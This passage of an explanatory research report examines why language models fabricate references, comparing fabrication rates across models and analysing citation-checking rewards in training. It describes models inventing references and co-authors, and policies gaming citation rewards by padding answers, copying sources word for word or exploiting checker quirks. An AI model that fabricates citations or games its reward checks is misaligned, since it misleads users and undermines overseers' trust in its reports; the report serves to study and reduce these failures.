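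Poor recall explains much of the variation between models. For every developer that supplied models of several sizes, the smallest produced the fewest references that Topaz and colleagues could verify, and one model with 3 billion parameters fabricated references 98.4% of the time. Even the better models often got only part of a reference right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of responses, but Opus 4.6 listed the correct authors for 79% of those papers and Sonnet 4.5 for only 29%. The usual mistake was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors, which a judge reading only the text would be unlikely to notice.

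Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, mainly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, saying it couldn't supply reliable details. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Sonnet 4.5, an older model, almost never declined and fabricated in 13.0% of responses, so the references Opus 4.8 gave were not more reliable, even though it declined more often. The two models may not have answered the same passages equally often. A developer can evidently produce a model that often refuses to guess, but 24 of the 26 models rarely or never refused.

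*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models released in 2025 with their 2026 successors from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on research-level mathematics, without internet access. The newer models cited far more. The number of fabricated references per response rose in all four pairs, and several-fold in three, even where the share of references that were fake did not increase. Naboulsi's table shows the same pattern in the previous generation of models.

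The researchers conjecture that the cause is reinforcement learning with search tools. A model rewarded for grounding its claims in pages it has retrieved may learn to cite routinely and keep doing so when it has no search tool. If so, training that rewards citing real sources could still lead a model to cite false ones when it can't search.

### Assistants and research agents with web access

Search removes most of the need to invent references, and some recent tests found very few. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* asked several tools for papers on four cardiology topics and found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 gave ten fabricated references, 17% of its total. All ten came after the eleventh item in a list, and nine were on an emerging topic for which the researchers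 had requested 22 articles. The requested number seems to have mattered most here, as the instruction-following explanation would predict.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) checked 641 references that three tools from mid-2025 supplied for eight projects. Google's Gemini fabricated 21 of 306 references, GPT-4o fabricated 1 of 196, and ChatGPT Deep Research fabricated none of 139. The newer ChatGPT Pro 5.5 fabricated none of 40 on a single project, but even a tool that fabricates 7% of its references would have about a one-in-twenty chance of fabricating none in a sample that size.

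In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. They counted a link as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3.0% to 13.3% of links were hallucinated, depending on the system.

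Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, hallucinated a combined 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for chatbots with ordinary search. The combined figure mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which gave 113 links per report and hallucinated 13.3% of them, or about 15. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per report and hallucinated 3.5% of them, or between one and two. Despite linking to about 15 non-existent pages per report, Gemini's agent had one of the top quality scores on the benchmark that supplied the questions.

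Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but this is doubtful because a real page that went offline without being archived would count as hallucinated. They also tested only whether a page had existed. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, as the irrelevant citations in Search Arena did. Most of the ten systems are from 2025 or earlier.

Some current models omit citation details more often than they invent them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on writing BibTeX reference entries. Only 46% to 54% of the entries were completely correct, but the most common error was a missing field. GPT-5 had the highest fabrication rate, at 2.2% of fields.

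These studies differ too much in task and scoring to rank the systems across them. They also cover only finished products, so they can't isolate the effect of preference training.

### Denser prose after post-training

Post-training also changes how models write when nobody has asked for sources. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, including news, fiction, blogs and academic articles, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the models' continuations with the human authors' own on 66 grammatical and rhetorical features.

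The base versions of Llama 3 used most stylistic features about as often as people did. The instruction-tuned versions wrote less like people, in dense, noun-heavy prose. They and OpenAI's GPT-4o used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction" or "robustness") 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. GPT-4o also used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often as people did. Larger models wrote much like smaller ones, so size doesn't explain the change. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a Llama 3.1 base model came closest to human writing overall.

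The new style is formal in some ways and not in others. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays by people alone, and also had 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. It describes the result as impersonal and academic. But Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used the passive without a named agent, which is common in scientific papers, about half as often as people did. GPT-4o also used "tapestry" and "camaraderie", which don't make a claim look better supported, at more than 150 times the human rate.

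Judges' preferences could have produced this style. The reward model that He and colleagues examined seemed to give higher scores to formal, technical wording, and raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed more errors in authoritative answers. But Chen and colleagues found that people rated answers with more numbers and names slightly lower. Reinhart and colleagues mention both raters' preferences and the choice of training tasks, such as summarising, as possible causes of the differences between models. They compared only base and finished versions of Llama, so their data, unlike Naboulsi's, can't separate the effects of supervised examples from those of preference training.

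*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific writing by people and by language models and found that the models' text was denser but contained fewer references. When asked to improve a human text, the models often removed its references. Scientists cite far more than most writers, so a model could cite more than its base version and still cite less than they do. But the deletions suggest that post-training did not teach these models to add evidence cues wherever they could.

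## Rewarding citations that have been checked

Developers who train their own models can vary the reward, which isn't possible when comparing finished models. Several have used a reward that depends on whether each source supports its claim. They mainly wanted better citations, but their results also help show whether rewards shape how models cite. If they do, a model trained with this reward should cite more accurately than one trained without it.

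### One answer under different rewards

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, describes a typical check. The agent puts each cited claim between tags that name its sources, so a program can split the report into claims and look up the text behind each citation. A language model then gives the claim two scores, one for whether the cited text supports it (recall) and one for whether that text contains key information relevant to it (precision). The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, and the citation reward is the average over all claims. If a claim has no citation, the model decides whether it needs one, giving a factual claim zero for recall and a transition or summary full marks.

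Huang, Hu and colleagues had earlier used a points system in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024). Each sentence gains 0.2 if its cited passages support it and loses 0.2 otherwise. Each citation also gains 0.2 if it helps to support its sentence and loses 0.2 if it doesn't. A third part of the reward, left out of the example below, adds 0.2 for each required key fact the answer contains and subtracts 0.2 for each one it omits.

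Suppose an answer about study music makes three claims, each with a citation:

- Lyrics make reading harder. The cited study exists and found this.
- Quiet instrumental music does less harm. The cited paper exists but is about running speed.
- Lyrics cut comprehension by 23%. The cited Cambridge study is invented.

The table compares a careless judge, whose preference amounts to 0.2 per citation, with the two rewards for support.

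| Version of the answer | 0.2 per citation | Points for support | Average per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three citations as above | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.33 |
| Two bad citations removed, claims kept | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.33 |
| Two bad citations and their claims removed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Real support found for all three claims | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| First version plus three trivial claims with real support | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

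The careless judge gives the first and fourth versions the same score, so the policy gains nothing by looking for real support. Both rewards for support give the two versions clearly different scores, but a policy could exploit either one. The average gives full marks to an answer with a single well-supported claim, so a policy could do well by saying very little. The points system rewards every extra supported claim, so a policy could pad its answer with sourced remarks such as "Many students listen to music". The padded answer in the last row still has both bad citations, yet it earns twice as many points as the answer that makes only the one supported claim. Developers also need to reward usefulness.

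In both systems the model cites text that a search has retrieved, so a citation that matches none of that text fails automatically. For a chatbot that writes references from memory, the developer would first have to check whether the work exists. Database matching alone may not be enough to determine that, as Naboulsi's hand check showed.

### The checkers' own mistakes

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as citation checkers. The researchers generated a long report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims. A program tested whether each link worked, and the language models then judged whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the facts. One altered claim called the Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant to the claim but doesn't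 support it, because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

The report contained 624 pairs of a claim and a source. Six language models proposed labels for the pairs, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled the disagreements. Leung and colleagues made the test hard on purpose, so only 18.4% of the pairs counted as supported.

The checkers rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of altered claims, depending on the kind of alteration. These rates are far above the one in six at which inventing references stopped raising the average reward in the earlier example. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that checkers reject good citations. When checking factual support, gpt-oss-120b rejected 47% of good citations and GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18%.

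Their figures suggest that the direction of the errors depends on the checker. The published accuracy scores and rejection rates imply these approximate counts:

| Checker | Supporting citations rejected | Non-supporting citations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 54 of 115 | 12 of 509 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 of 115 | 71 of 509 |

GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted more citations than it wrongly rejected, and about 43% of the citations it accepted did not support their claims. Many of these probably involved unaltered claims. About 60% of the claims were altered, but more than 80% of the claim-citation pairs failed, so some of the original citations must also have been faulty. The breakdown by type of alteration leaves out those original citations.

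The most expensive checker cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences in accuracy on factual support between the eight checkers were within the margin of error. However, the test used only one artificial report, and Leung and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the checkers. A policy in training could learn which kinds of unsupported claim a checker tends to accept, which would raise the checker's error rate above the one in this test.

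### Training a model on support

Huang and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, a small model that rarely cited anything. They first trained it to imitate cited answers from ChatGPT. Then they had it write several continuations at each sentence, kept the ones that scored best on their reward, and trained it on those. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with the same reward. For every question, the model received five retrieved passages to cite. The table gives percentages before and after the two stages that used the reward.

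| Test questions | Citation recall | Citation precision | Key facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions (ASQA) | 74.8 → 77.8 | 68.0 → 76.3 | 35.6 → 40.1 |
| Questions with lists as answers (QAMPARI) | 18.7 → 19.5 | 18.9 → 20.0 | 17.3 → 16.7 |
| Requests for explanations (ELI5) | 49.7 → 60.9 | 45.7 → 60.2 | 12.0 → 11.5 |

Citations improved most on requests for explanations and hardly at all on lists. The answers themselves improved clearly only on the ambiguous questions.

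In one variant, Huang and colleagues removed the citation part of the reward and kept the part for key facts. Citation recall was 50%, compared with 78% under the full reward, on the ambiguous questions, and 41%, compared with 61%, on requests for explanations. The answers were also longer and included slightly more of the key facts. Since only the reward differed, this is good evidence that rewards affect how accurately a model cites, and it suggests that citations can become less accurate even if the reward ignores them. It doesn't test whether judges who like unchecked citations cause fabrication, because neither reward favored citations regardless of whether the sources supported the claims.

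Some of the improvement may be specific to the scoring method. The same program judged whether passages supported a sentence during training and scored the finished model, so the model could gain by learning that program's quirks. The model's answers also stayed closer to the wording of the passages, which makes support easier to establish. The percentages reported for a sample of 30 answers imply 19 citation errors. Twelve were misreadings of the cited passages, six were unnecessary citations of irrelevant passages, and one mixed up the passage numbers.

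Better support did not make the answers noticeably more truthful. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions the model had not trained on, the share of sentences with adequate support rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, while the share of claims that were factual went from 83.5% to 83.8%. A supported claim can still be false if the source is wrong, and Huang and colleagues warn that the web pages used for these questions contain a lot of noisy and biased material. The model didn't pad its answers here, which shrank from about 3.4 sentences to 2.9.

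### Research agents

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports. Most of its reward came from rubrics, which are lists of requirements that a second language model wrote for each question after running a search. During training, the second model added requirements based on the strengths and weaknesses of the first model's answers. The first model also received smaller rewards for format, use of search and citations that supported its claims.

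Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on a benchmark of scientific questions that measures citation precision, citation recall and answer quality. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6.

The citation reward's contribution is less clear. Shao and colleagues switched it off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps because it had stopped improving performance and its many calls to a judge slowed training dramatically. Citation performance later dropped, and they switched the reward back on at step 3,350. The drop could mean that the reward had been maintaining the model's citation habits, but other things also changed over those 2,700 steps. In a separate test, they continued one training run both with and without the citation reward and found comparable performance, so they credit the rubrics for the gains. But a comparison of overall performance could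 miss a modest change in citations, and citation habits learned early may take a long time to fade.

A model can also exploit the citation reward by copying retrieved text word for word, which can maximise citation precision. Shao and colleagues give this as an example of behaviour that a new rubric item can penalise. Checking whether sources support the claims would not catch the copying, because every copied sentence matches its source.

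Their results also suggest that checkers need not be expensive. When they used a small open model, Qwen3 8B, as judge and rubric writer in place of the GPT models, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6. Both are well above the 53.9 from before reinforcement learning, even though Qwen3 8B is also the model they had started training from.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains search agents on questions with short, known answers, which an agent can reach by a shortcut or a guess. Its reward includes a bonus for citing evidence that connects the question to the answer, but only if the final answer is correct, so a false answer gets no bonus even when its citations support it. The rule works only where somebody already knows the answer, so it would be hard to apply to most questions that people ask a chatbot.

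*ATTRICITE* (2026) takes passages from published papers and rewards a model for finding the work that the author cited. No judge has to decide what counts as support, but a model that found a different paper that was equally good or better would get no reward.

Models quickly learn to satisfy a reward for the form of citations. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains models to write peer reviews and replies to them, and part of its reward checks that every citation marker matches an entry in the reference list, with no duplicates. The citation score rose sharply and levelled off within the first 100 of 800 training steps, while the scores for content kept improving until the end. The check is useful because researchers voting in ResearchQA penalised mismatched citations, but a list of invented works could pass it.

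Checking claims one at a time also misses one-sided selection of evidence. An answer that cites three real studies in which music harmed concentration, and omits five that found no effect, would get full marks for support. Nakano and colleagues warned of this in the WebGPT paper, and Shao and colleagues list selective citation among the risks of their own system. Rubrics could help by requiring an answer to mention conflicting findings, provided the search behind the rubric found them.

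### Adding fact checks to a preference score

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, kept an ordinary reward model and added the results of other checks to its score:

total reward = preference score + factual accuracy + compliance with instructions

The system first decides which checks a question needs. To check facts, a language model lists the factual differences between two answers, writes queries about them, gathers evidence and scores each answer. Checking only the differences avoids a great deal of searching. The system doesn't open citations, so a true claim with an invented study attached could still score well.

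The combined system, using GPT-4o mini for the checking, chose the right answer in 72.5% of test pairs, compared with 56.5% for the reward model alone. Accuracy improved more, from 34.6% to 60.2%, on a set of pairs where the worse answer had the more attractive style.

Peng and colleagues also tested the effect on training. They had a model write eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, ranked the answers once with the checks and once without, and trained a copy of the model on each ranking with direct preference optimisation. This time Llama 3 8B checked the facts. On trivia questions, the starting model scored 54.8%, the copy trained on the ordinary reward scored 51.6%, and the copy trained with the checks scored 55.3%. Ratings of general conversation were almost the same for both copies, at 6.0 and 6.1 out of 10. The fact checks alone may not explain the difference in accuracy, because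 the new reward also checked whether answers followed instructions.

In all these results, the fact checker relied on its language model's internal knowledge. Scores fell when it was given Google search, from 72.5% to 70.3% with GPT-4o mini and from 63.2% to 62.5% with Llama 3 8B. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results misled the checker. Both models are old and weak by current standards, so newer models may use search better.

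Opening a named source is also easier for a judge than finding evidence from scratch. But the judge in Naboulsi's study missed some fabricated references even though it could search for the exact reference.

### Correcting scores for style

Trying to remove the reward for appearances takes less work than opening the sources. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, a method that does this without retraining the reward model. CIRM uses 500 sample items to look for neurons (individual numbers inside the network) whose values rise or fall with a feature such as bold text. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM fixes those neurons at their median values, roughly as if every answer had the same amount of bold text. It changes less than 2% of the neurons.

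The five features corrected for were length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words shared with the question. None of these is an evidence cue, but one of the paper's examples contains one. The question is why leaves change colour, and a long answer with bold text falsely claims that scientists "have recently shown" that trees release an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX gave this answer −3.03, slightly above the −3.05 it gave a short correct answer. With CIRM, the false answer scored −3.13 and the correct one −3.06. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this reduced the false answer's predicted chance of winning only from 50.4% to 48.4%.

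The effects on training were also small. Shinoda and colleagues used the corrected scores to build preference data for two language models, with two reward models for each. Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points in three of the four cases and fell by 0.3 in the fourth.

Subtracting points for length raised FsfairX's accuracy from 49.8% to 59.6% when the better answer was the plainer one, but lowered it from 88.4% to 82.4% when the better answer was the more stylish one. CIRM changed each figure by less than one point.

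Penalizing references would probably involve the same trade-off, as judgments would improve for answers that cite for show and worsen for answers whose sources are real. CIRM might not avoid this either, since neurons that respond to the number of citations may also respond to how well an answer explains its evidence. The retraining that He and colleagues tried with RewardExplainer has the same problem, as does the earlier dataset of biases by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

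Public leaderboards can correct their rankings in a similar way. They use the kind of regression described earlier to estimate how much a feature such as length affects votes, then subtract that effect from each chatbot's score. If citations have a weight of 0.2, a chatbot that always has one standard deviation more citations than its opponents and wins 55% of its contests would be rated equal to them. Miroyan and colleagues adjusted Search Arena's scores this way.

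Adjusting win rates for length can change which of two models seems better. Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on preferences from FsfairX, with and without the length penalty, and compared the results on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model. The penalty lowered the raw win rate from 49.7% to 46.9% but raised the length-adjusted win rate from 37.8% to 44.0%. Whether the penalty helped depends on whether the extra length was useful, which neither win rate measures.

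Adjusting a chatbot's score for citations would unfairly lower it if voters liked the chatbot's research rather than the citations that came with it. The adjustment also leaves the votes unchanged, so a reward model trained on the raw votes would still learn whatever preference for citations they contain.

### Credit for abstaining

Any reward for citations has to score admissions of having no source, such as "I could not find a study on this." Huang and colleagues' points system would deduct 0.2 for that sentence because no passage supports it. Under DEEPRUBRIC's rule, a judge could decide that the sentence needs no citation and give it full marks.

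The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks could be adapted to references. With the confidence threshold at 0.8, a verified reference would gain one point, a false one would lose four, and answering "I don't know" would score zero. At 70% confidence in a reference, the expected score for citing it would be 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so "I don't know" would be the better answer. At 90% confidence, the expected score would be 0.5, so citing would be better.

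Errors by the checker change how sure the policy should be before it cites a source. If the checker makes no errors, and a pass earns one point while a failure loses one, the policy should cite whenever it is more than 50% sure that the source supports the claim. This threshold rises to 53% with the error rates calculated above for GPT-5.4-mini, and to 94% with those for gpt-oss-120b, which rejected nearly half of the good citations. Leung and colleagues warn that a strict checker may teach models to cite too little, and judging by these figures, the effect could be large. Developers could compensate by measuring the checker's error rates in advance and reducing the penalty for a failure.

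An ordinary preference reward may also discourage a model from abstaining. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment disliked refusals, so a reward that adds a preference score to a citation check could still favour a confident guess.

A model can abstain often without abstaining on the right questions. Claude Opus 4.8 often declined in the test by Topaz and colleagues, yet fabricated about a fifth of the references it gave. A developer could check whether training had taught a model when to abstain by using questions like Naboulsi's, some with a real source and some with none, and counting how often the model declines each kind.
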